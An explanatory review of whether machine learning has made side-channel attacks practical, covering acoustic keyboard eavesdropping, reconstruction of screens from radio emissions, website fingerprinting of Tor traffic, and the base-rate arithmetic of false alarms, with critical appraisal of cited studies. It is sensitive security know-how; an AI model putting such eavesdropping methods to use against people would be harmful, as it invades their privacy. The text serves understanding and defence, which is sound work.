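# Which impractical published attacks machine learning has made feasible

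## What makes a published attack impractical

Many published attacks work in a laboratory but pose no practical threat outside it, because the eavesdropper would have to be too close to the victim or check hundreds of wrong guesses for every right one. Machine learning, in which a computer learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, has a reputation for removing such difficulties. Whether it does depends on the attack, particularly on what made it impractical.

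### Side channels, emanations and traffic analysis

A side channel is information that a device or service leaks through sound, radio emission, power use, timing or message size instead of its intended output. On a keyboard, for example, the Enter key and the space bar sound different. *A Survey on Acoustic Side Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (Taheritajar, Mahmoudpour Harris and Rahaeimehr, 2022) attributes such differences mainly to where each key strikes the plate beneath it, and to the typist's habits of finger, pressure and angle.

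An emanation is an unintended physical signal, such as sound or radio waves, that carries information about what a device is doing. People receive some emanations without trying to. In *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (1985), Wim van Eck mentioned several complaints to the Dutch radio authorities from people whose television sets were picking up information from a nearby travel agency.

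Traffic analysis means inferring what people do online from the size, timing and direction of encrypted messages, without decrypting them. *Introducing Traffic Analysis* (Danezis and Clayton, 2007) describes how British police use the same reasoning to find cannabis farms by looking for unusually heavy use of electricity, since growers keep the plants warm under artificial sunlight. Encryption hides a document's words but not its size, so an observer might work out which company's report an investment banker was downloading. Website fingerprinting is traffic analysis that tries to tell which website a person is visiting. Researchers often aim it at Tor, a network that hides its users' destinations by passing their encrypted traffic through three relays, most of them run by volunteers.

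### How a classifier learns

The machine-learning part of these attacks is usually a classifier, a program that assigns labels to signals. In *Whisper Leak*, an experiment at Microsoft, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone watching encrypted chatbot traffic could tell that a user was asking about the legality of money laundering. They put 100 phrasings of that question and up to 11,716 unrelated questions to each of 28 language models, and kept only the sizes and timings of the encrypted messages that came back. They labelled each recording "target" or "other". These labelled recordings are training data, the examples from which a model learns to link a signal to its cause. Typically, the classifier predicts a label, compares it with the true one and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce its error, repeating this many thousands of times.

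McDonald and Bar Or then tested their classifiers on 20 phrasings that they had held back from training. This test was necessary because a model can fit its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. Picek (2025) describes this failure, called overfitting, in *A Deep Dive into Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*.

Held-back examples do not catch every mistake, though. A classifier learns whatever separates the labels, which may not be what the researcher intended. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, trained a detector for malicious Android apps on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese app markets. One of the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as harmless was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned where apps came from. When the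 researchers took both kinds of app from Google's store, the share of malicious apps that the detector found fell from 96% to 85%. An eavesdropper's classifier can similarly learn the quirks of one laboratory's microphone or network connection.

### What holds attacks back

A published attack is often impractical because its signal is too weak or too mixed up with other signals. According to *TEMPEST*, the NSA's declassified history of emanations, a piece of paper between a keyboard and a pick-up device is usually enough to spoil the recording. Researchers do not always check how much noise their attacks can tolerate. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle et al., 2026) reviewed 83 papers from 2014 to 2024 on side channels inside processors. Of the papers to which the question applied, 37% did not measure resistance to noise and another 26% measured it only partially. Machine learning looks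 more promising against noise than against the other obstacles, because much of what classifiers do is find faint patterns among irrelevant variation.

Missing training data is a more awkward obstacle, because machine learning creates much of the need for it. Picek notes that someone who wants to learn how a chip's power use relates to its secret key must have a copy of the device. Similarly, an eavesdropper on a keyboard needs examples that resemble the victim's keyboard and typing. Buying the same model of keyboard helps provide these, though Taheritajar and colleagues warn that the success rate may be lower. Sometimes another person's typing can replace the victim's. Danezis and Clayton recount research where this worked on a remote-login system, using the pauses between keystrokes to narrow down a password.

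Countermeasures stop some attacks and only make others harder. Engineers can shield a machine or mask its signal with other signals, and chip designers try to keep a chip's power use from depending on the values it is processing. McDonald and Bar Or tried three ways of disguising chatbot traffic, which all weakened their attack but didn't stop it. Protection also costs money and causes inconvenience. Van Eck estimated that thorough shielding could double or triple the price of a screen, which is one reason a known countermeasure may be missing from most of the equipment in use.

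An attack can also be impractical because it needs skilled labour. Danezis and Clayton observe that computers can collect and sort traffic data cheaply, whereas extracting intelligence from radio conversations requires a trained person to listen to every transmission, often in a foreign language. Repeating a published attack can take skilled work too. Fayolle and colleagues found that papers frequently leave out engineering details needed to repeat the work, and that an attack may fail or need heavy adaptation on a new generation of processors. An expert may therefore have to redo at least part of the work for each new target.

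The remaining obstacle is false alarms, which the next part covers because they need some arithmetic. Access is a more basic obstacle than any of these. According to *The Spy in the Sandbox* (2015), the main practical limit on side-channel attacks is that most require the attacker to be close to the victim, while attacks on a processor's memory cache typically require the attacker to run a program on the victim's machine. No amount of training data gives an attacker that access, such as a microphone in the victim's room. The paper's advance was to launch a cache attack from a web page that the victim only had to open, which changed how the attacker gained access but not how well they could read the signal.

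### The arithmetic of false alarms

Researchers test classifiers in a closed world, where only known targets occur and the classifier merely has to choose among them, or in an open world, where anything else may occur too. In an open world, the classifier must also recognise when a signal matches none of the targets. Recall is the share of true targets that an attack finds, and precision is the share of its positive identifications that are correct. A more cautious classifier usually gains precision and loses recall, a trade-off described in *RegulaTor* (2020), a paper on defending against website fingerprinting.

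Precision depends on something outside the classifier: the base rate, or how often the thing being looked for occurs among everything observed. With the false-alarm rate as the share of non-targets that the classifier wrongly flags, the relation is

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

Suppose that 1 visit in 1,000 goes to a page on an attacker's watch list, that recall is 95%, and that 1% of other visits raise a false alarm. For 100,000 visits the counts are these:

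| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to target pages | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other visits | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All visits | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Precision is 95 out of 1,094, or about 9%. Better recall would hardly change it, since a classifier that missed nothing would still be wrong in ten alarms out of eleven. To raise precision to 90%, the attacker would have to cut false alarms from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 9,500. The same classifier would also reach 90% precision if 9% of visits went to target pages. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) gives both, reporting a precision of 0.956 at a base rate of 9%.

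In 2013, Mike Perry applied this arithmetic to website fingerprinting in the Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks*. He calculated that with a recall of 60%, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and a base rate of 0.1%, only about one alarm in ten would be correct. He also calculated that at a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, 18% of users would be falsely suspected within 100 page loads, and 86.5% within 1,000. This second calculation treats page loads as independent, which probably makes the attack look less practical than it is. Perry pointed out that false alarms come from particular pages whose traffic resembles the target's, so they would be concentrated among the people who read those pages, and fewer users overall would be suspected.

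Repeated visits can make up for low recall, though not for false alarms of that kind. Wang argued in *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2018) that an attacker who misses many visits will still catch someone who keeps returning to the same page, if the alarms are reliable. McDonald and Bar Or likewise assumed that people carrying out surveillance would rather miss targets than chase innocent users. They projected that, with 10,000 other conversations for every target, their attack would reach 100% precision at 5% to 20% recall on 17 of the 28 models.

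The projection goes further than the data support. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had been tested and none had raised an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 1 in 4,000. At that rate, more than nine in ten flagged conversations would be false alarms.

### Budgets and goals

Whether 9% precision makes an attack useless depends on the attacker's goal. It would not support a prosecution, but it might be enough for an agency choosing whom to watch more closely. In the example, the alarms cut 100,000 visits down to 1,094 while keeping 95 of the 100 that mattered. Danezis and Clayton report that armies often use traffic analysis this way, to select targets for more expensive surveillance. Perry ranked three goals by difficulty: blocking certain pages, identifying everyone who visits a small set of pages, and recognising every page a user opens. An attack that is adequate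 for one of these goals can be useless for another. The attacker's budget matters as much as the goal. Danezis and Clayton point out that research on civilian traffic analysis has concentrated on cheap attacks because the adversaries studied, such as companies, criminals and local governments, lack a military budget.

People who dismiss an attack seldom say which attacker's budget or goal they have in mind. Perry wrote that the Tor Project was "still skeptical" of website fingerprinting in the real world and that minimal defences would keep it "unusable in practice". The Tor Project's *A technical summary of the Usenix fingerprinting paper* later referred readers to his post for the reasons such papers "have historically overestimated the risks for users". Perry had good grounds, given the false-alarm rates researchers were reporting at the time. But his judgement was also a decision about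 how much defence to build, and such a decision can remain in place after the evidence no longer supports it.

During the Second World War, a researcher at a Bell Telephone laboratory noticed that an encryption device for teleprinters produced a spike on a distant oscilloscope every time it stepped, and that he could read the unencrypted message from the spikes. The US Army's Signal Corps doubted that this would work outside the laboratory. By the NSA's account, which gives the words as hearsay, its officers refused to halt their operations over a "dubious and esoteric laboratory phenomenon" and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up about 80 feet from the Corps' cipher centre in New York, recorded signals for an hour, and a few hours later handed over about 75% of the unencrypted text.

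This impressed the Signal Corps, but it rejected Bell's shielded version of the machine, which shed heat poorly and was awkward to maintain. Instead, it told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across. The edge of such a zone is about 50 feet from its centre, much closer than the distance at which Bell had just read the messages. After the war the problem was forgotten until the CIA rediscovered it by accident in 1951.

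Van Eck described a similar belief about computer screens in the 1980s. People thought that only professionals with very sophisticated equipment could reconstruct a screen's picture from its radio emissions, so they left ordinary business equipment unprotected. Van Eck reconstructed the picture with a normal television receiver. The apparent technical obstacle was largely a wrong guess about the price, which he corrected without machine learning.

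### Levels of evidence and tests for a case

The wartime episode also produced two different kinds of evidence. The spikes on the oscilloscope were a laboratory result, meaning success under controlled conditions. The recording made across a New York street was a realistic test, or success under conditions close to real ones. Recorded use (documented use by an attacker) is much rarer. Kuhn remarked in *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* that there were few published cases of anyone gaining a practical benefit from emanations, and he gave the commonly quoted example of eavesdropping on field telephones in the First World War.

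Much of the research has been tested only in the laboratory. Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers from leading security conferences that relied on machine learning, and judged that lab-only evaluation was at least partly a problem in more than half. Every paper had at least three of the ten faults on their list. Fayolle and colleagues found that 17% of papers on processor attacks reported tests only in highly controlled or simplified surroundings. The two figures are not really comparable because the groups used different criteria.

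To count as an impractical attack that machine learning made feasible, a case has to pass four tests.

1. Somebody published the attack before its machine-learning version appeared. McDonald and Bar Or's attack on chatbots, taken by itself, does not qualify, because it relied on classifiers from the start and there was no earlier, impractical version for them to rescue.

2. A source names the obstacle, preferably one written before the improvement. Otherwise it is too easy to decide in hindsight that an attack must have been impractical, and to pick whichever obstacle the new method happens to overcome.

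3. A comparison shows that machine learning removed the obstacle. Microphones, receivers and processors improve too, so the fair comparison runs old and new methods on the same data. Such comparisons are scarce. Fayolle and colleagues judged 67% of the 52 papers to which the criterion applied to have compared themselves unfairly with earlier work, mostly by citing raw numbers from different equipment or conditions. Simple methods also deserve a trial. When Arp and colleagues re-examined a neural network for finding flaws in software, a plain linear classifier did better on the same data.

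4. The result survives a realistic test. For a keyboard attack that might mean an unfamiliar typist in a noisy room, and for traffic analysis an open world with a believable base rate. Recorded use is not necessary, since an attack can become feasible before any attacker has tried it.

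## Recovering typed text from keyboard sounds

The published record starts in 2004 with *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations*, in which Asonov and Agrawal trained a small neural network to tell keys apart by their clicks. They tested three explanations of why keys sound different, and their results pointed to each key's position on the plate beneath it. When they cut the plate up so that each key stood on its own piece, the network could no longer tell the keys apart. Removing neighbouring keys did not confuse the network, which ruled out the neighbours as the cause. Tiny differences between the keys themselves were not the cause either, because when the researchers swapped K and L, the network mistook each for the other.

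Maurya (2026), in *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards*, describes a recording as

x = h ∗ s,

where s is the sound of the key press itself, h is the combined effect of the keyboard, the room and the microphone, and ∗ stands for convolution, the operation by which a filter reshapes a sound. An eavesdropper wants s but records only x. The separation isn't really that clean, because the plate is part of the keyboard and is also what makes one key differ from another. Still, the formula shows why a classifier trained on one keyboard may fail on the next, where h is different. A new typist changes s, and background noise adds something to x that belongs to neither.

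### Doing without labelled recordings

Asonov and Agrawal trained a network on 100 clicks of each of 30 keys, and it identified 79% of 300 new clicks. On a second keyboard of the same model it identified only 28%, though the right key was among its four best guesses about half the time. They thought this accuracy might be too low for reading text. Differences between typists seemed to matter less. A network trained on clicks of constant force did badly when the force varied, but training on varied clicks fixed this, and a network trained that way worked well on three people whose typing was not in its training data. However, that test used only two keys, which are much easier to tell apart than 30.

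An attacker therefore needed labelled recordings of the victim's own keyboard, which were hard to obtain. In *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations Revisited*, Zhuang, Zhou and Tygar (2005) pointed out that a hidden camera could supply the labels but would usually show the keys being pressed, making the sound recording unnecessary. They removed the need for labels by using the regularities of English.

Their program sorted the clicks of one long recording into groups that sounded alike. If every key sounded the same each time, the groups would form a simple substitution cipher, which codebreakers have long solved from the statistics of the language. Real clicks vary, so one key ends up in several groups and one group contains several keys, and the program had to work with probabilities. If a click could be either H or J and the letter before it was probably T, then H was the better guess, because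 "th" is far more common in English than "tj". Another stage corrected spelling and grammar. The program then took the words that it had corrected least, treated them as labelled examples, trained a classifier on them and went through the recording again, three times in all. For a recording of about 12 minutes, accuracy rose as follows:

| Stage | Characters correct | Words correct |
|---|---|---|
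| Groups of sounds and letter-pair statistics | 76% | 35% |
| With spelling and grammar correction | 87% | 75% |
| Classifier after three rounds, without correction | 92% | 66% |
| Classifier after three rounds, with correction | 96% | 90% |

The attack finally recovered 95% and 92% of characters in two noisier recordings, and 90% to 94% on three other keyboards. It was not fully automatic. In three of the four main recordings, the researchers corrected the program's detection of keystrokes by hand. They also identified several dozen space bar presses by ear, though the program could work without this step. One person did the typing in all four recordings, entirely in lower case.

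In 2005, machine learning removed the need for labelled recordings when recovering English prose, provided that the victim typed for at least about five minutes. The advance did not come from neural networks. Zhuang and colleagues compared three kinds of classifier, and the neural network was the least accurate, with 92% of characters correct compared with 96% for a simple linear method.

### Passwords and passphrases

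Language statistics don't help with a random password, where any character can follow any other. In *A Closer Look at Keyboard Acoustic Emanations* (2010), Halevi and Saxena identified at best 64% of characters from sound alone when both the training data and the password came from hunt-and-peck typing. When the victim touch-typed, this fell to around 40%. If errors are independent, an attacker would recover an entire eight-character password about 3% of the time at the higher rate and less than 0.1% of the time at the lower one. Zhuang and colleagues reported about 90% accuracy on random characters, but they had first trained their classifier on about ten minutes of English typed by the same person on the same keyboard.

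A passphrase made of several random words falls between ordinary text and a random password, since each word is in the dictionary but the words don't form a sentence. *Practical Acoustic Eavesdropping On Typed Passphrases* (Fürst and Aßmuth, 2025) used 223 recordings from nine people on nine keyboards. Like Zhuang and colleagues, it grouped similar clicks without labels and used no deep learning (neural networks with many layers). A single grouping recovered 7 passphrases in full. Trying ten groupings raised this to 19, or about 9% of the recordings, mostly from the same few people.

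Even that rate depended partly on favourable conditions. Participants avoided pressing a key before releasing the previous one, although many typists do this routinely. The researchers discarded recordings in which a microphone's noise reduction had removed the clicks. They also counted longer words as recovered with up to three letters wrong, assuming a dictionary would correct them. The low yield is not surprising, because language statistics help very little when the text is only three to eight unrelated words.

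### The 95% result

Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad (2023) reported the best-known results in the field in *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards*. They used an image-recognition network to identify keystrokes from pictures of their sounds, with a reported accuracy of 95% for recordings from a phone beside the laptop and 93% for recordings made over Zoom.

These are narrow laboratory results. The researchers pressed each of 36 keys on one MacBook 25 times in a row, randomly divided the presses into training and test data, and tested each classifier on 180 of them. The test presses therefore came from the same runs as the training presses, and none came from typing words. The Zoom meeting had one participant, whose own computer made the recording, so the sound never travelled to another caller. The Zoom result was also fragile. In preliminary trials, when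 the researchers divided the data so that every key was equally represented, accuracy never exceeded 52%.

Internet calls help an eavesdropper mainly by providing a microphone in the victim's room, and attacks on them do not depend on deep learning. Harrison and colleagues report that Compagno and colleagues attacked Skype calls in 2017, on six laptops of three models. When the attacker knew the victim's typing style, a simple statistical classifier had the right key among its five best guesses 91.7% of the time. Harrison and colleagues' neural network reached 93% counting only its best guess, which is harder, but the two groups used different recordings, so the network may not account for all of the improvement.

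### Unfamiliar keyboards

In *DECKER*, Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) recorded a much larger sample of 53 people typing on 37 laptop keyboards. Four standard deep-learning models identified between 89% and 95% of keys on keyboards they had trained on, but only 48% to 58% on others. Maurya attributes the drop to such models learning to recognise the keyboard instead of the key.

To fix this, the group trained a model to discard whatever identifies the keyboard. They added a filter meant to undo h, altered some training recordings to imitate keyboards they didn't have, and penalised the model whenever a second classifier could identify the keyboard. Accuracy on unfamiliar keyboards rose to 81%. Removing only the filter lowered it to 64%. A simple classifier identified the keyboard from the model's internal representation 22% of the time with the filter, compared with 94% without it,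 which supports Maurya's explanation.

Deep learning seems to have made the difference here in analyzing the sound itself, but it was not the only method that worked. Harrison and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bai, Liu and Song that used support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and reached 72% on unknown victims and keyboards, although that study covered only two laptops.

Maurya and colleagues also passed their output through language models, which raised the share of correct characters from 81% to as much as 93%. The models raised the share of passwords recovered exactly by 8 to 12 percentage points for the kind people invent, and by at most 3 points for random strings. The group reports that 43% of sentences came out perfectly before any language correction, which is hard to reconcile with 81% accuracy per character. If errors were independent, a 40-character sentence would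 come out perfectly about once in 4,000 attempts. Either the errors were heavily concentrated in some recordings or the test sentences were very short.

### Shorter recordings

In *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text*, Okada, Ito and colleagues (2026) returned to Zhuang and colleagues' problem of recovering typed text without labelled recordings from any keyboard. They suspected that the sound held enough information but that earlier attacks had used it poorly. To test this, they recorded three business-style emails being typed on each of four laptops and gave the same sound measurements to three decoders, the programs that turn groups of clicks into text. They scored each decoder as one minus its edit rate, which is the number of single-character edits needed to correct its output divided by the length of the text.

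After 150 keystrokes, Okada and colleagues' decoder scored 0.941, or about nine wrong characters. A decoder of the type that Zhuang and colleagues used scored 0.397 and a dictionary-based one 0.311, even after a large language model had corrected their output. Correcting the text at the end evidently comes too late, because by then the decoder has chosen the letters and discarded the information about how uncertain each choice was. Okada and colleagues' decoder applied a small neural language model before settling which letter each group of clicks stood for. It then used the corrected text to revise the letter choices, and repeated the cycle.

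All three decoders worked from the same recordings, so a better microphone cannot explain the gap. The new decoder mainly saves time. At the typing speeds the group measured, 150 keystrokes take about a minute, while Zhuang and colleagues needed five minutes or more. The older method partly catches up with longer recordings, reaching 0.732 at 400 keystrokes. With only 100 keystrokes, the new one fails too, scoring 0.442.

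Okada and colleagues also recorded through a wall and over real calls on Google Meet, Microsoft Teams and Zoom, where reaching a score of about 0.9 generally took 150 to 250 keystrokes. These tests were close to realistic, except that the rooms were quiet, the researchers had switched off the call software's noise suppression, and they checked keystroke detection by hand.

### Background noise

Background noise can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy, as a group in Warsaw showed in 2026. In *Deep Learning for Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards. Sterile vs. Noisy Environments*, Przybytniowska, Żychowski and Mańdziuk recorded typing on a MacBook in a quiet home, by a window open to street traffic, and near a running washing machine and a dishwasher. A model trained only on the quiet recordings identified 88% of keys in quiet and 13% in noise. A different model, trained only on the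 noisy recordings, identified 79% in noise and 71% in quiet.

Asonov and Agrawal had the same problem with typing force, and they also solved it by varying the training data. In the Warsaw study, however, the test noise came from the same window and appliances as the training noise, so an attacker who doesn't know what the victim's room sounds like might do considerably worse than 79%.

A match between training and use probably also explains why noise had so little effect on Zhuang and colleagues' attack. Their classifier learned from the victim's own recording, noise included. Okada and colleagues' method does the same, but it held up well against only some noises. In tests with one laptop and one text, steady hiss at 60 decibels, roughly the loudness of conversation, barely affected the score from vibrations recorded at the far end of a desk, three metres away. A babble of voices at the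 same loudness cut the score from above 0.95 to below 0.4. Over Google Meet, that babble defeated the attack with 200 keystrokes but not with 300. Through a wall, either noise defeated it at 50 decibels.

Language models can correct many of the errors if the text is predictable. Przybytniowska and colleagues used one to correct short, everyday sentences typed in noise, such as "Did you see the news?", and the average number of wrong characters per sentence fell from 8.4 to 0.4. In a database query, the model restored the commands but gave the year as 2023 when the typist had entered 2024. Eavesdroppers often want such details, and they can't tell from the corrected text that a plausible number is wrong.

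### Which obstacles fell

Most of these findings rest on few people and few keyboards:

| Study | Typists | Keyboards |
|---|---|---|
| Asonov and Agrawal | 1, plus 3 in a two-key test | 3 of one model in the cross-keyboard test |
| Zhuang and colleagues | 1 in the main recordings | 4 |
| Harrison and colleagues | not stated | 1 |
| Fürst and Aßmuth | 9 | 9 |
| Maurya and colleagues | 53 | 37 |
| Przybytniowska and colleagues | "a limited number" | 1 in the noise tests |
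| Okada and colleagues | not stated | 4 |

The obstacle most clearly overcome is the need for labelled recordings, which language statistics and simple classifiers removed in 2005. Neural language models have since cut the amount of typing required to about a minute. Because these models combine deep learning with language statistics, it makes little sense to credit one over the other for the 2026 results. Deep learning applied to the sound itself has produced one substantial improvement, from 58% to 81% on unfamiliar keyboards, and that result depends on a single dataset. Noise, especially other people's voices, remains a partial obstacle. An attacker trying to recover random passwords still has only the sound to work from.

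The first published version of keyboard eavesdropping already used a neural network, so machine learning did not, strictly speaking, turn an impractical attack into a practical one. It did make a more dangerous version feasible, in which the attacker has never had access to the victim's keyboard. So far that version works on ordinary prose typed in a fairly quiet room.

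## Reading screens from their radio emissions

Eavesdropping on screens worked long before anyone applied machine learning to it. In 1985 van Eck obtained a clear picture about 50 metres from an ordinary display and about 10 metres from one in a metal case. He estimated that better reception could extend these distances to around 1 kilometre and 200 metres. All his displays met the radio-interference limits then being proposed, so meeting those limits did not prevent eavesdropping. He also copied a word processor's screen from a car parked outside the building, and did the same in London for a BBC programme. Many people watched his team work there in daylight, and nobody asked what they were doing.

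Displays of that period drew their picture line by line, as televisions did, and leaked a signal that resembled a broadcast. They also redrew the same picture dozens of times a second, as screens still do, so an eavesdropper can average many copies to cancel much of the noise and keep the picture.

Kuhn (2003), in *Compromising emanations*, used a computer to read text from the radio emissions of an analogue display 3 metres away. He averaged repeated copies of the picture, cut the result into single characters and matched each to the most similar stored example. With many copies averaged, 0.13% of characters were misread, compared with 34% when he averaged far fewer. The matching method was very simple, and the task was easy because all the characters had the same width and the stored examples came from the same recording.

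Kuhn (2004), in *Electromagnetic Eavesdropping Risks of Flat-Panel Displays*, found that the flat panels then replacing older screens could be at least as vulnerable, although many people believed they leaked nothing. In the laptop he tested, the signal came mainly from the cable connecting the panel to the rest of the machine. He read text from that laptop 10 metres away, through three plasterboard walls, without a trained model.

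### How digital encoding scrambles the picture

On an analogue cable, the signal for one colour is a row of pulses, each as tall as the corresponding pixel is bright. *Coordinated Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks for Voter–Ballot Linking* (2026), which examines Brazilian voting terminals, writes it as

x(t) = Σ x[n] · p(t − nT),

where x[n] is the brightness of pixel n, p is the shape of a pulse, T is the time each pixel takes, and the sum runs over all pixels. Someone who plots the strength of the leaked signal line by line gets a rough picture of the screen.

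On HDMI cables and the older DVI cables, encoded bits replace brightness in the formula. A computer uses eight bits for each of a pixel's red, green and blue values, and the cable carries ten bits for each value. The encoder first rewrites the eight bits so that the signal switches less often between 0 and 1, and adds a ninth bit to record how it rewrote them. It then inverts the rewritten bits if that helps even out the number of 0s and 1s sent so far, and adds a tenth bit to record whether it did.

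This encoding breaks the link between brightness and signal, though it wasn't meant to hide anything. Similar shades can produce very different signals, and a single colour can produce different signals at different points on the same line. For instance, a plain black area is sent as a repeating cycle of nine code words and a plain white area as a cycle of seven, so an eavesdropper can see stripes where the screen shows a uniform colour.

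Kuhn found that this encoding noticeably degraded text but left some of it readable, and that the result depended heavily on the colours displayed. He also argued that digital formats make the leaked signal easier to receive from a distance. Both can be true because the encoding mainly makes it harder to turn the signal back into a picture, not to pick it up.

*Deep-TEMPEST* (Fernández, Martínez and colleagues, 2024) points out that affordable receivers take measurements much more slowly than the cable sends bits, so each measurement blends several tens of bits. As a result, the exact bits cannot be recovered.

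### Restoring the picture

Fernández and colleagues, who work at the University of the Republic in Montevideo, therefore treated the task as restoring a degraded image, much as one might sharpen a blurred photograph. They describe the problem as

Y = T(X) + N,

where X is the picture on the screen, Y is the received signal arranged as a picture, T is everything that the encoding and the receiver do to X, and N is noise. Many pictures could have produced roughly the same Y, but few of them look like a web page or a document. The group trained a neural network on pairs of X and Y so that it would learn to produce a likely original.

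Lemarchand, Marlin and colleagues (2019) had already tried deep learning on this problem, and retrieved more than 57% of characters from analogue and digital signals. Fernández and colleagues considered that work less realistic because it processed small patches containing only a few characters, whereas their own network restored whole screens.

Their material consisted of 1,302 real captures and 2,189 simulated ones, showing online shops, conference papers and other web pages. To score a result, they ran text-recognition software on the original and on the restored picture, and counted the percentage of characters that differed. They tested on 300 real captures held back from training:

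| How the picture was produced | Characters wrong |
|---|---|
| Existing software, no network | 92% |
| Network trained on simulated captures | 49% |
| Network trained on real captures, signal strength only | 44% |
| Network trained on real captures, full signal | 35% |
| Network trained on simulated captures, then on real ones | 30% |

The existing software discarded phase, the point a radio wave has reached in its cycle, which the "full signal" includes. Nearly 50 of the 62 percentage points gained came from applying a network to the same kind of strength-only picture that the existing software produced. Keeping the phase and adding simulated examples account for the rest.

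The simulated examples matter more than their small share of the gain suggests. Real captures were slow to collect because the researchers had to align each one pixel by pixel with the original image. Their simulator, built from a mathematical model of the cable and the receiver, can turn any screenshot into a training example with almost no effort. After training on simulations, the network needed fewer than 90 real captures to match one trained on all 882. Simulation thus replaced most of the real training data, but not all of it, as the 49% for simulation alone shows.

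It is debatable how useful text with an error rate of about a third would be. Fernández and colleagues call 35% excellent because a person could fill in most of the remaining text. Kuhn described his own transcript, with 34% of characters wrong, as "very severely distorted" and not directly usable for searching, though he agreed that a reader could guess most of it. Guessing works for prose but, as with keyboard sounds, helps little with a password or an account number.

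The 92% is also a weak baseline. The network worked on one picture at a time, as the existing software apparently did, and the group left combining successive pictures to future work. Yet Kuhn got from 34% to 0.13% by averaging more pictures, and text usually stays on a screen long enough for that. The experiment shows that a network greatly improves a single noisy picture, but not how much it would improve a well-averaged one.

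The laboratory tests also covered a narrow range of conditions. The group trained the network for one screen resolution, and in an example at another resolution it got half the characters wrong. In simulation, unfamiliar fonts raised the error rate from about 30% to 49%, although a little more training brought it back down. The antenna stood fairly close to the cable, at a distance the paper does not give, because the researchers were trying to improve on existing software, not to show how far the attack reaches.

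### Distance and better reception

In *Reconstruction of the image captured by TempestSDR*, Tuch and Ostertág (2025) worked on range and legibility separately, so the effect of better reception can be distinguished from that of machine learning. In a hallway test on an analogue cable, better reception alone extended the range from about 50 centimetres to about 20 metres. The pictures were still noisy, so the researchers trained neural networks to clean them up. The better network, which had the same design as the one in *Deep-TEMPEST*, reduced the share of wrong characters from 86% to 46%.

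That is close to the 44% that Fernández and colleagues reported for a network given only signal strength, which suggests that their main gain was not due to chance. But the 46% is an average over analogue and digital connections at several distances, so readers can learn little from it about how legible the text was at 20 metres. Tuch and Ostertág also captured each screen image eight times, and do not say whether they kept all eight captures together when dividing the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the network may have been tested on screens it was also trained on.

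Tuch and Ostertág cite earlier work that exceeded the 20 metres. In 2020, De Meulemeester and colleagues reconstructed the picture on a high-definition display from 80 metres, using professional reception equipment and no trained network.

Erdeljan and Kuhn (2024), at Cambridge, made digital signals more legible by conventional means. In *Benefits of Coherent Demodulation for Eavesdropping on HDMI Emissions*, they kept the phase while averaging successive pictures, which made text easier to read at 5 metres in all six colour combinations they compared. One combination used a defence Kuhn had proposed in 2004, which hides text by randomising part of each pixel's colour value. This defence had worked very well against reception that measured only signal strength, but keeping the phase made some of the text identifiable.

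A year later, Erdeljan and Kuhn (2025), in *Multiband Pixel Colour Classification from HDMI Emissions*, tried to remove the stripes that the encoding produces. They recorded an unchanging screen several times from 12 metres away, in the corridor of an ordinary office building, and aligned the recordings so that each pixel had several measurements. They then grouped pixels with similar measurements, assuming that each group corresponded to one code word or combination of code words. Finally, they merged groups that repeatedly followed one another in a cycle into a single colour. Some words that had been lost among the stripes, including a file name, became readable.

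The two researchers call these results "far from perfect" and give no error rate, and the screen they read had a very low resolution by current standards. Still, they tested distance more realistically than *Deep-TEMPEST* did, and they needed no training data or neural network. Grouping similar measurements is machine learning in a loose sense, as it was when Zhuang and colleagues grouped keyboard clicks. But here the researchers set the similarity threshold themselves after inspecting the data, and most of the improvement came from careful alignment and knowing how the encoding works.

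None of these papers compares a trained network with the Cambridge methods on the same recordings, so nobody can yet say which recovers more text. Machine learning contributed to neither the gains in distance nor the fall in cost. Kuhn observed in *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* that the steady improvement of computer chips, known as Moore's law, had put the necessary signal processing within reach of people other than well-funded spies. Fernández and colleagues credit general-purpose radio receivers, which leave most of the processing to software, with making the attack affordable.

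Machine learning has clearly improved a computer's ability to read a poor picture of a digital screen. This matters most to an eavesdropper with too many pictures to read in person, since Kuhn found transcribing them by hand slow and laborious. But three in ten characters in the automatic transcript are still wrong, so it would need a lot of human correction.

### Who is at risk

TechSpot's *AI can see what's on your screen by reading HDMI electromagnetic radiation* quotes Federico Larroca, one of the researchers behind *Deep-TEMPEST*, who does not think most people need to worry much. He said the attack does worry governments and could be a problem for anyone who really cares about security. He believes such attacks already happen in highly sensitive government and industrial settings, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI can snoop on your computer screen*.

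That is an expert's opinion, not recorded use. The OECD's *AI-Driven HDMI Cable Data Theft Technique Unveiled* (2024), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, found no specific, confirmed case of harm. The entry also describes the technique as enabling real-time espionage, but Fernández and colleagues say their system takes seconds per picture and is "hardly real-time".

Sensitive sites shield equipment, rooms or whole buildings. Altering the displayed picture is a cheaper defence. Fernández and colleagues defeated their own network with a shaded background, and they made most of the text illegible to it by adding noise too faint for a user to notice. They tested both methods only on a network that had not been trained on pictures altered in these ways.

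Newer connections may again change how feasible the attack is. Tuch and Ostertág say their approach cannot read compressed video, which the latest version of HDMI allows. But *Reflecthernet* (2026), a paper on eavesdropping with implanted hardware, cites research showing that DisplayPort, another digital link, emits patterns related to the picture even though it scrambles its data. According to the same paper, weak signals, noise and shielding still make it difficult to recover data from a device's own emissions.

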